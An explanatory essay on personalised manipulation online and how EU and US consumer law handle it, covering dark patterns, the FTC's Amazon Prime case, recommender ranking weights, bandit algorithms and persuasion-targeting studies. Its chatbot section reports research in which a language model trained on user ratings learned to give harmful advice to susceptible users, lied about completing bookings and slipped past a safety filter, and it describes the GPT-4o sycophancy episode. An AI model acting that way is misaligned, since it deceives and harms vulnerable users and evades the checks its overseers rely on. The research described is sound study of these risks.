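# Personalised manipulation online and the limits of consumer and competition law

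## Manipulative design and the laws written against it

Personalised manipulation means using data about a particular person to learn what they find hard to resist, then using that knowledge to sell them something or keep them on a service. A shop might find out which customers give in to a countdown clock and show the clock only to them. Consumer law and competition law both bear on the practice, but legislators wrote most of that law for advertisements and shop windows that looked the same to everyone. Lawyers disagree about how well it carries over, with some wanting new rules and others thinking the existing ones are good enough if regulators use them.

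Manipulative design, the older problem and the one courts know best, uses an interface to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness. The designer Harry Brignull named such interfaces "dark patterns" in 2010, and many regulators still use the term. One common example is a clock that counts down beside a special offer, even though the offer remains available after the clock reaches zero. Another is a subscription that takes one click to start but a long search through menus to cancel. Some pop-ups have a cheerful button for accepting an offer but make people click a statement that they don't like saving money to refuse it.

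Estimates of how common these designs are depend on what is counted. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) reviews the main surveys. Mathur and colleagues crawled 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances, including false countdown clocks on 140 sites, as well as 22 outside companies that sold such designs ready-made. Geronimo and colleagues found them in 95% of 240 popular apps, but they counted any interface that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. Their definition includes many designs that are merely annoying, so the figure is a poor guide to how many apps break the law. The designs do seem to work. Luguri and Strahilevitz found in experiments that even mild ones got significantly more people to take up a dubious service, particularly people with less education.

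### Where persuasion ends

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. On their account, persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative and they know it is happening. Manipulation influences a person's decision without their awareness, by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Nearly everyone has some of these weaknesses, such as a dislike of missing out, while others are specific to one person or moment. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one of several ways to manipulate.

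The false clock fits this scheme easily because it is a lie. The cancellation maze need not involve deception or coercion, since every label in it may be accurate and the exit does exist. It works because people get tired or distracted and give up.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion. Ordinary advertising is full of influences that people don't notice, from the music in a shop to prices that end in 99, and few people would want to ban all of it. So being hidden cannot be enough to make an influence manipulative, and the distinction depends mostly on whether the influence exploits a weakness. But the same inclination can be a weakness in one person and a matter of taste in another. A gym advertisement in the first week of January reaches people when their resolve is strongest. Whether it exploits or helps them depends partly on how they will feel about the membership in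 March, which neither they nor the advertiser know in January.

The shaming button raises the opposite difficulty, because anyone can see what its designer was trying to do. If it is manipulation, as it seems to be, then manipulation does not have to be hidden. Defenders of the definition can reply that people see the wording without noticing its effect on them, and sometimes that will be true.

Companies can adopt manipulative designs without meaning to, although the word "exploiting" suggests intent. They often choose designs by A/B testing, in which they show different versions to different groups of users and keep the one that gets the better result. Dickinson points out that a version can win such a test because it confuses people. In the extreme case, swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons would raise the number of people who join a mailing list, and a team that looked only at the total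 might take this for good design. The team would have put users on a list they did not want without planning to trick anyone.

### Two legal models

Legislators have mostly avoided defining manipulation. They prohibit certain acts and certain effects, and a court then asks whether a design fits.

The EU's main instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), which national authorities and courts enforce. The European Commission wants to reform these rules through a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. The directive's blacklist, set out in an annex, names practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove that they affected anyone. One of the original 31 entries covers falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer, as fake countdown clocks do.

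Two broader prohibitions cover misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it gives false information, presents true information deceptively, or leaves out something the consumer needs to decide. It is aggressive if it relies on harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to put the consumer under pressure. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, courts must consider any onerous obstacles a trader puts in the way of someone who wants to end a contract, a description that fits the cancellation maze well. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying or staying subscribed. EU courts take the average consumer to be reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

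A practice that these rules don't catch may still fall under a general clause. The clause forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty expected of a decent trader in that business, and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The shaming button probably falls under this clause or under undue influence. It is not an easy case for a regulator, because the trader can answer that a reasonably observant adult can cope with a little sarcasm.

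In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A design is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. As Dickinson stresses, the company's intentions do not matter, so a misleading design that emerges by accident from an A/B test can be as unlawful as a deliberate trick.

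Unfairness is a separate charge, and it does not require that anyone believed anything false. The FTC has to establish three elements:

- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Disputes over manipulative design are usually about the second element. A company can argue that the price was on the page and that a careful customer would have read it. The FTC can answer that the company built the page so that careful reading was unlikely. Under the EU directive, by contrast, the test is whether a decision was distorted, and proof of injury is not required. The European test therefore looks easier to meet, but only where there is an identifiable decision.

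### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's case against Amazon over Prime illustrates what these older rules can do. When the agency sued in June 2023, a Prime membership cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and renewed automatically until the customer cancelled.

According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), shoppers on their way to the checkout could not avoid a page with a large orange button that read, in one version, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. To refuse, the shopper had to find a small blue link about not wanting fast, free shipping. The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

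Customers could join Prime in one or two clicks, but leaving took at least six, across four pages and fifteen options. The button marked "End Membership" only opened a process that Amazon staff called Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. Customers had to confirm repeatedly that they wanted to leave, while the pages offered them discounts, reminders and the option to pause. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports, citing internal documents leaked to the news site Insider, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad.

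Much of the evidence came from Amazon's own files, most usefully from its records of a series of experiments. In 2018 a team tested a clearer page on a small share of US customers. The button mentioned a 30-day free trial, the link simply said "No Thanks", and the price and renewal terms moved out of the small print. Sign-ups fell, and Amazon dropped the changes. In 2019 a senior executive allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon did introduce a clearer page in the United States, found that Prime would miss its financial goals, and went back to the old page within months. Amazon judged the Prime department largely by its number of subscribers, which gave the department a reason to avoid changes that reduced sign-ups.

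A fall in sign-ups does not by itself prove that the old page tricked anyone, because some of the lost customers may have understood the offer but found it less tempting in plainer words. But the FTC had other evidence suggesting that customers had been misled. Amazon had surveyed departing members, some of whom said they had never meant to join, and in 2020 it had estimated how many subscribers did not know they were subscribers. (The public version of the complaint redacts both figures.) The FTC also had evidence that many people who entered Iliad and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, which would be odd if they had decided that Prime was worth keeping.

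Amazon disputed nearly all of this. Its employees testified that only a small number of customers joined by accident, and its experts said that shoppers know such pages well and could find and complete the cancellation process. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued five days before the trial, left most of the dispute to the jury. The judge held that a reasonable jury could find for either side on whether Amazon had stated its terms clearly, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple.

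The FTC won one narrow point outright. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers subscriptions and similar offers, requires sellers to disclose all material terms before they obtain the customer's billing information. Amazon took the billing details first. The judge could see the violation from the order of the pages, without deciding where persuasion becomes manipulation.

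ROSCA also allows civil penalties, at that time up to $50,120 for each violation, whereas Section 5 alone does not ordinarily carry a fine for a first offence. The court agreed with Amazon that the broader unfairness charge could not survive without the ROSCA claim about consent. So the old law that helped the FTC most here was a specific rule against one well-known trick, backed by the general standard.

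The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury could reach a verdict, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC said about 35 million consumers were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each, or just under three months of Prime. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for refusing Prime, state the price and renewal terms conspicuously, and let people cancel by the same method they had used to join. It admitted no wrongdoing, and Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quotes the company as saying that it and its executives "have always followed the law".

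European authorities had obtained a similar change sooner and with less conflict. In 2022, after the European Commission and national consumer agencies objected, Amazon agreed to let European customers cancel in two clicks.

All of this was provable largely because customers had seen much the same screens. The court noted that the main Prime page was "personalized" according to things like a customer's past dealings with Amazon and the contents of the shopping cart. But this mostly meant choosing among a limited set of pages, and the prominent button and the less noticeable option to decline recurred across them. The judge could therefore look at a sample screenshot and ask what a reasonable consumer would make of it. Amazon's test results were informative for the same reason, since they averaged the responses of thousands of people to a page that many others would also see.

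Even so, the FTC had trouble obtaining the evidence. It alleged that Amazon had produced fewer than 9,000 documents after a year of investigation, and that the agency discovered how much was missing only when Business Insider published leaked material in March 2022.

In 2021 Prime staff drafted an internal memorandum on how easy cancelling should be. One option was to simplify the process for some customers "while taking others through a longer path". The executives made no changes at the time. Had they chosen that option, the case against Amazon would have been harder to prove. A single screenshot would have established little, and investigators would have had to find out who got the longer path and how Amazon picked them. A survey of all customers might have looked reassuring, because those given the short path would have raised the average.

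The legal scholar Ryan Calo described this problem early, in "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014). Earlier writers had worried that companies exploit mistakes that nearly all consumers make. Calo argued that an online seller can go further, because it records how each customer behaves and designs the setting in which that customer decides. It can look for one person's weakness and the moment when that person is most likely to give in. In the Prime case, a judge could ask whether a page would mislead a reasonable consumer. It is much less clear what a judge should ask when software chooses the screen, offer or moment separately for each user.

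## How a system learns what works on each user

Software that chooses what to show each user runs in a loop. It records what a person does, uses that record to infer something about them, predicts how they would respond to each thing it could show them, and shows one. The person's response is added to the record and informs the next choice. A large service makes billions of these choices, and no employee reviews them individually.

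The record consists mostly of behaviour, because people tell a shop very little about themselves. A shop can log what they searched for, how long they stayed on each page, what they put in the basket and took out again, and whether they opened last week's email. A long record can be revealing even when each entry is dull by itself. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed this in 2013 using the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. From the likes alone, their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, though it was less accurate at predicting personality.

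EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour. Such inferences cover both lasting traits, such as impulsiveness, and passing states, such as being tired or short of money. A seller deciding when to make an offer may care more about the passing states. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

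Many current systems never name the trait or state. They represent each user as a long list of numbers, which the software adjusts until the list predicts that user's actions well. The social network X, formerly Twitter, combines such a list with the user's recent activity, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the company's published code. No number in such a list is labelled "anxious", but if anxious people tend to respond to the same things, their lists will become similar and the system will treat them alike. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had never tried to detect anxiety, even though its software was acting on it.

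The same methods can predict how to sell to someone as well as what to sell them. Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles, who began writing about this around 2010, called the result a persuasion profile, meaning a record or learned estimate of which kinds of appeal work on a given person. One customer may respond to scarcity ("only 3 left"), another to social proof, which is the influence of what other people are doing ("2,000 people bought this today"). A profile like this could be useful to almost any seller, not only the shop that compiled it. An insurer, for example, would have little use for a customer's taste in running shoes but could use the fact that they tend to give in to deadlines.

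### What a ranking score rewards

Once a system can predict responses, somebody has to decide which responses to value. In a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, that decision usually takes the form of a list of weights.

X's "For You" feed is the best public example because the company published its weights along with the code in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Earlier releases revealed less. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 weights in an older repository, all set to zero by default, so readers could see the structure of the formula but not what X was using it to promote. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is exactly what X runs.

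For each post and each viewer, the model makes about sixty predictions. It estimates how likely this viewer is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and also how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(copy link) + … + wₙ × P(report)

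In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The table below applies these weights to two posts the system could show one user. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the other terms.

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Contribution | Stranger's provocative claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
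| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| **Score** | | | **0.168** | | **0.295** |

The provocative claim scores much higher than the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo and thirty times as likely to report the claim. X then adjusts the scores, for instance by multiplying those of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, but the claim would still come first. A second user, who seldom argues with strangers, might have only a 1% chance of replying to the claim. The claim's score would then fall to 0.045, and the photo would come first. The same formula and weights apply to both users, but their feeds differ because the model predicts that they will behave differently.

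*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, not the number of reports or likes the post has received. That chance is nearly always tiny, so it needs a large weight to matter. Many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

A score like this gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, whether the viewer is likely to write in delight or in fury. The negative weights help to offset this. In a commentary on the formula that Twitter released in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback, because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. That helps people who notice that they would rather not have seen something, but it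 does much less for people who enjoy an argument at the time and regret it later.

Companies can also change the weights easily, and they do. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X's weight for replies fell from 13.5 in the 2023 system to 5 in August 2026. By early December, according to Peter Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for marking a post "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick also found that X had begun labelling posts that push people to reply, and that the label is meant to remove predicted replies from a post's score. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is in force. Still, X seems to have concluded that its formula had been rewarding some replies it shouldn't have.

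People choose how much weight to give each prediction the software learns to make. This will matter in deciding who is responsible for what a user saw.

### Learning by experiment

Predictions based on past behaviour are limited because past data may contain no example of what a company wants to try. To find out whether a new message works, the company has to show it to people.

The simplest way to learn what works is an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a design. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in sales can be attributed to the versions rather than to the visitors. The test finds the version that works best on average, but individual users may respond very differently.

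Suppose that a shop can put either a scarcity message or a social proof message beside a product. Half of its visitors buy 10% of the time when they see the scarcity message and 4% of the time when they see social proof. The other half are the reverse. An A/B test gives the same result for both messages:

½ × 10% + ½ × 4% = 7%

Each visitor is two and a half times as likely to buy with one message as with the other, but the team sees a tie and may conclude that the wording makes no difference. If the shop could tell the two groups apart and show each the message that works better on it, it would sell to 10% of visitors. With 100,000 visitors, that is 10,000 sales instead of 7,000, for the same product at the same price.

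The 10% figure is a ceiling, since it assumes that the shop always guesses the group correctly. If the shop is right three times out of four, sales fall to 8.5%. If it is right half the time, they fall back to 7%, no better than if it chose at random. The numbers were also chosen to make the effect as stark as possible. Personalisation adds little where nearly everyone prefers the same message, and experiments are needed to measure how much real people differ.

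A contextual bandit is an algorithm that finds such groups by itself. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds must divide their money between trying them all and playing whichever has paid best so far. The algorithm similarly divides its attempts between trying different messages and sending whichever has worked best so far. "Contextual" means that its choice takes into account who will see the message.

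A visitor might arrive late in the evening, on a phone, from a site that lists discounts. The algorithm estimates that visitors like this one buy 8% of the time with the scarcity message and 5% with social proof, so it usually shows the scarcity message. On a small share of visits it shows social proof anyway, in case the estimate is wrong. It then updates its estimate for similar visitors based on whether this one buys. The experiment can run indefinitely, and nobody has to define the groups in advance or know what their members have in common.

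The food delivery company DoorDash said it preferred a bandit for the messages that ask its couriers to work because a model that only predicted responses would keep messaging couriers who already responded often and never test whether the others would respond too. Couriers' responses also change over time. A student, for example, may respond readily during the holidays but hardly at all in term.

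### Who would have bought anyway

Predicting who will buy after seeing a message is different from predicting whose decision the message will change. A loyal customer may have a 30% chance of buying with a reminder and a 29% chance without one, while a hesitant customer may have a 6% chance with it and a 1% chance without. A system that targets only the likeliest buyers will send the reminder to the loyal customer, whose chance of buying rises by one percentage point, rather than to the hesitant customer, whose chance would rise by five.

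Uplift modelling addresses this by estimating the change that the message causes:

τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, shown) − P(Y = 1 | x, not shown)

Here x stands for all the data the system has about the person, and Y = 1 means that the person acts, for example by buying. The uplift, τ (tau), is one percentage point for the loyal customer and five for the hesitant one, so the hesitant one gets the reminder. Uplift can also be negative, as when an email about a subscription reminds somebody to cancel it. A company that models uplift will not send that person the email.

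Nobody can measure τ directly for an individual, because the same person cannot both see and not see a message at the same moment. The company has to withhold the message from some people at random, compare them with similar people who received it, and use the difference as an estimate for everyone of that kind. In the shop example, suppose every visitor would buy 4% of the time with no message. Scarcity then has an uplift of six percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, while social proof has an uplift of zero in the first and six in the second.

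Where uplift is high, the message is changing the person's decision. Some of these people were undecided and needed a piece of information, such as the fact that the shop delivers to their town. Others find a certain kind of pressure hard to resist. The formula does not distinguish between the two groups. Uplift is also close to the EU directive's test of whether a practice changes the average consumer's decision. A seller with a good uplift model has an estimate of this effect for many kinds of consumer, though perhaps not for the directive's average consumer.

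### Duolingo's reminders

Companies rarely describe these systems in detail, but the language-learning app Duolingo did so in 2020, in a paper by its researchers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles. The app sends people a daily reminder to practise, chosen from a pool of templates. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo: the AI behind the meme*, the company tested new templates on a few learners before adding them to the pool, but then chose among them at random. Yancey and Settles replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm. Duolingo Research has released the paper's data, which cover 200 million reminders over 35 days and show which template each one used and whether the user "converted" by doing a lesson within two hours.

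An ordinary bandit was unsuitable partly because some templates apply only to certain users. A message about keeping up a streak makes sense only for users who have been practising every day, and those users are likely to practise whatever the message. The streak template would therefore look very effective in a simple table of results. Yancey and Settles instead compared users who received it with users who qualified for it but received a different message, which is the same reasoning as in uplift modelling.

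A reminder also loses some of its effect when it is repeated the next day, so the algorithm lowers a template's score for a user who has just received it and lets the score recover over the following days.

The new system raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a version that was already good. These gains from changing one line of text are small, but for an app with millions of users they add up to a lot of people. The personalisation was slight by later standards. The algorithm estimated each template's effect from users in general, and its choices varied between individuals mainly because of which templates they qualified for and which they had seen recently.

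Twitter also personalised the timing of notifications. *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, reports that a system that decided when to notify each user improved retention in an experiment on the live service. X's 2026 code contains a bandit for a newer purpose, choosing which posts by little-known authors to try out on viewers, but it is switched off by default.

It is hard to tell from Duolingo's records whether any of this is manipulation. The data scientist Vicki Boykis, writing about the company's system, mentions one reminder that arrives often and "makes me feel super guilty every time". The guilt may be a useful push towards something Boykis wants to do anyway, or it may spoil an evening for the sake of Duolingo's user figures. In both cases, the system would record that it sent one template and that Boykis did a lesson within two hours.

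### What the sales data leave out

The shop example has the same gap. Of every hundred visitors in the first group, ten buy after seeing the scarcity message. Five of them may have been planning to buy for weeks and were glad to learn that stock was low. The other five may have panicked and will regret the purchase next week. The shop's database records all ten purchases the same way, as Y = 1.

If all ten buyers had panicked, the database would look the same and the algorithm would have made the same choices afterwards. It selects the message with the highest estimated P(Y = 1 | x, message), and how well informed the buyers were does not change that estimate. The algorithm will therefore move towards exploiting people if that sells even slightly better than informing them. For many products it probably moves towards informing them instead, because people who get what they want tend to come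 back, which makes informing them sell better.

A company can reduce the problem by defining success as a purchase that the customer still has after 60 days, or one that leads to no complaint. This would exclude some panic purchases, but it would still count unwanted purchases by everyone who finds returning things too much trouble. For subscriptions, this approach can even make things worse, because people who have forgotten about a subscription keep paying for it, and a system that measures success by retention will count them as ideal customers.

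Other data can sometimes reveal the difference, like the evidence of unused Prime memberships in the Amazon case. So a company may well be able to find out which customers it has served badly. But the company has to decide to look for them and to accept lower sales in order to treat them better, because an algorithm that optimises sign-ups will do neither.

### Exploitation that nobody planned

The first section described how a confusing page can win an A/B test without anyone meaning to confuse people. With personalisation, the software can also learn which people to confuse. It can learn to target lonely customers at night without an engineer instructing it to, as long as those customers buy more at night, the system has some data related to loneliness, and it earns a higher score when they buy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the same argument about chatbots, saying that manipulation can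 emerge from design choices and training without the system having any intention.

A bandit like the one described above picks the best option for a person as they are now. Reinforcement learning can also train software to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. Such software can use early actions to change the person in ways that make later rewards easier to get.

In a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, an algorithm that recommended political content earned a reward when users clicked. Although the researchers never told it to polarise anyone, it consistently learned to show users polarising material early on, because those who had become more partisan clicked more reliably on partisan posts afterwards. The researchers call this effect "user tampering".

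Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied the same incentive and tried to remove it. They trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to predict how a proposed recommender would shift people's preferences, so that a company could check for such shifts before release. They then penalised recommenders that moved simulated users too far from where their tastes would have gone without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still got plenty of engagement. However, somebody has to decide how far is too far, and "without interference" is hard to define for a person who gets most of their news from the feed.

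Short-term goals also have drawbacks. Eugene Yan, in *Push Notifications*, explains that unwelcome notifications lead people to switch them off or delete the app, yet most recommenders put too much emphasis on the immediate response. Twitter's engineers used reinforcement learning for their notifications for this reason. Training a system for longer-term results rewards it for not annoying people, but it also rewards it for shaping their preferences and behaviour.

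The most detailed experiment on learned targeting concerns chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a company trained a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process with the updated version.

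They tried four situations:

- a user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs;
- a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails;
- a user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

When harmful behaviour could win good ratings from all the simulated users, it appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant falsely claimed that it had made the booking. The user could not check this at the time and gave it a thumbs-up, which an honest error message would not have received.

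It is unrealistic to assume that everyone in therapy would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. The rest gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the other 98% properly. It identified the susceptible users from background information in the conversation, which hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The effect did not depend on these particular hints, and it persisted in a version that did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

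Nobody had asked the model to look for vulnerable people, but it could get the most approval only by sorting users. If it had treated everyone the same way, it would have lost the approval of either the 98%, by encouraging them, or the 2%, by being responsible. The researchers point out that this risk is lower when companies use paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general, much as the designer of a single page for all customers can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

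The targeting also made the problem harder to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people and agree with them) than it had before the training. The tests did not include the kind of person who set off the bad behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed this, and a user would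 find it harder to spot than a missing ticket.

In a further test, the model wrote out its reasoning in private before answering. It nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and sometimes it also planned to deceive them. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent, which is already a difficult question in law when the defendant is a company.

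### From simulations to products

These experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce targeted exploitation when some users reward it, but not how many such users there are. Williams and colleagues simulated susceptible users with language models instructed to approve of harmful answers. They argue that exploitation can emerge even if only a small minority of real people behave this way in some situations. It seems plausible that some do, since most people have at some time been grateful for bad advice they wanted to hear. It is still unknown how strongly real users would reward such answers, or how clearly their conversations would reveal that they are susceptible.

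The model was also trained on only a few kinds of conversation until its ratings stopped improving, whereas a commercial developer would train on a vast range of them and have people investigating complaints. But the effect did not seem limited to one small model, because harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models. The largest of these had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

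The recommender studies depend even more on their assumptions. Evans and Kasirzadeh had to specify how a simulated person's opinions change after seeing a political post. If they had assumed that people soon tire of one-sided content, the algorithm would have learned to behave differently. Their study is good evidence of what the algorithm does with users who respond as they assumed, but it doesn't show whether real people respond that way.

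Evidence from a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and applauded terrible ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In A/B tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

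The episode supports part of what Williams and colleagues found, that training on users' approval can make a chatbot worse for them, but it provides no evidence of targeting. Almost anyone could see the flattery, which helps explain why complaints came so quickly. If the update had flattered only one user in fifty, the other forty-nine would have had nothing to report. Researchers have since begun to look for ways to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants, the subject of *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). To find such manipulation in a product already on the market, they would need to compare what the same assistant tells different people.

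## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

In the previous section's invented example, a shop sold 10,000 items instead of 7,000 by matching its messages to its visitors. Real experiments have found anything from no gain to a sizeable one.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments measure different things. Comparing a message with no message shows whether it persuades, while comparing a tailored message with a good generic one shows how much the tailoring adds. Few trials look at whether the people who gave in are worse off. A chatbot could be extremely persuasive without knowing anything about the user, and a tailored advertisement could sell more without hurting any of its buyers. If nearly all of the effect came from the message itself rather than the tailoring, legal rules written for static designs, which look the same to everyone, would already cover most of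 the problem.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three Facebook campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database linking likes to personality questionnaires, so they knew, for example, that fans of the television series *Stargate* tended to be introverts.

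Researchers wrote some advertisements for introverted women and others for extraverted women on behalf of a British beauty retailer, and showed both sorts to both audiences. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matching advertisement, compared with about 10 in every 100,000 after a mismatched one. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If matching explains the entire difference in purchase rates, it produced around 84 of those purchases. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

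That campaign compared an advertisement matched to its audience with a mismatched one. This overstates the benefit of tailoring, since a shop that doesn't tailor would normally use something with general appeal. The third campaign was closer to the choice a seller faces. It promoted a puzzle game to people who already liked similar games, a group that was introverted on average. The company's usual text promised "intense action", while the new text offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. But every recipient belonged to the same broad audience, so some of the gain may have come from the new text having more general appeal. Matz and colleagues had evidence that general appeal did not explain all of the gain.

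The remaining campaign, for a crossword app, tailored its advertisements to people's openness to new experience. Conventional people installed the app more than twice as often when the advertisement matched their personality (0.96% against 0.41%). Among more adventurous people, the mismatched advertisement did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides which members see the advertisement, favouring those who are likely to respond. Suppose students respond to the extravert advertisement, so the software shows it mostly to them and shows the introvert advertisement to older women. The two groups then differ in age and income as well as in the advertisement they saw, and any of these could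 cause a difference in sales.

*Reply to Eckles et al* accepts that such software can threaten field studies in general but considers it highly unlikely to explain the original study's results. The study's design gives this some support. If Facebook had just found keener shoppers for one of the beauty advertisements, that advertisement should have sold better to both audiences, but each sold better to the audience it was tailored to. The results also held after a correction for age. Still, Facebook knows far more about its users than their age, and it could have found a different sort of shopper for each combination of audience and advertisement.

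Later work has made the objection look stronger. Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *The A/B Test Deception*, showed that the problem extends to the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers, because these tools still send each advertisement to a different mix of users. They call this divergent delivery. According to *A/B Testing Caution*, a textbook summary of their later research, it can distort both the size and the direction of a result. The 2017 campaigns are therefore suggestive evidence that matching works, but the 54% figure is not a reliable measure of how well.

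### The Commission's experiment

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, published in May 2022, surveyed popular websites and apps and found at least one manipulative design on 97% of them. It also included an experiment with 7,430 people in six EU countries. *The transaction test*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, later analysed the experiment in full.

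Participants first said how much money they would want in exchange for letting an entertainment service sell their data. They then chose between a package that protected their data and a cheaper one that sold it. The researchers set each person's discount €2.50 below the amount that person had named, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their own stated preference. Participants earned €5 for a choice consistent with that preference and 50 cents for an inconsistent one.

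Some participants saw a plain page. Others saw a page that hid the data terms behind three dots, or one with an emotional message urging them not to waste time looking for something to watch. Another group saw the emotional message with a picture matched to their answers to a personality questionnaire. Extraverts saw friends laughing in front of a television, and introverts saw one person relaxing alone. The idea came from the Facebook campaigns, but the researchers controlled which version each participant saw.

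They also varied how carefully people chose. Some people, standing in for the law's average consumer, earned a bonus for explaining their decision and took 144 seconds on average. Others, standing in for vulnerable consumers, lost money with every second that passed and took 24 seconds. The table shows how often people chose against their own stated preference.

| Page | With time to think | Under time pressure |
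|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Hidden data terms | +12.3 points | +5.8 points |
| Emotional message | +6.0 points | +4.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional message and matched picture | +9.8 points | +5.5 points |

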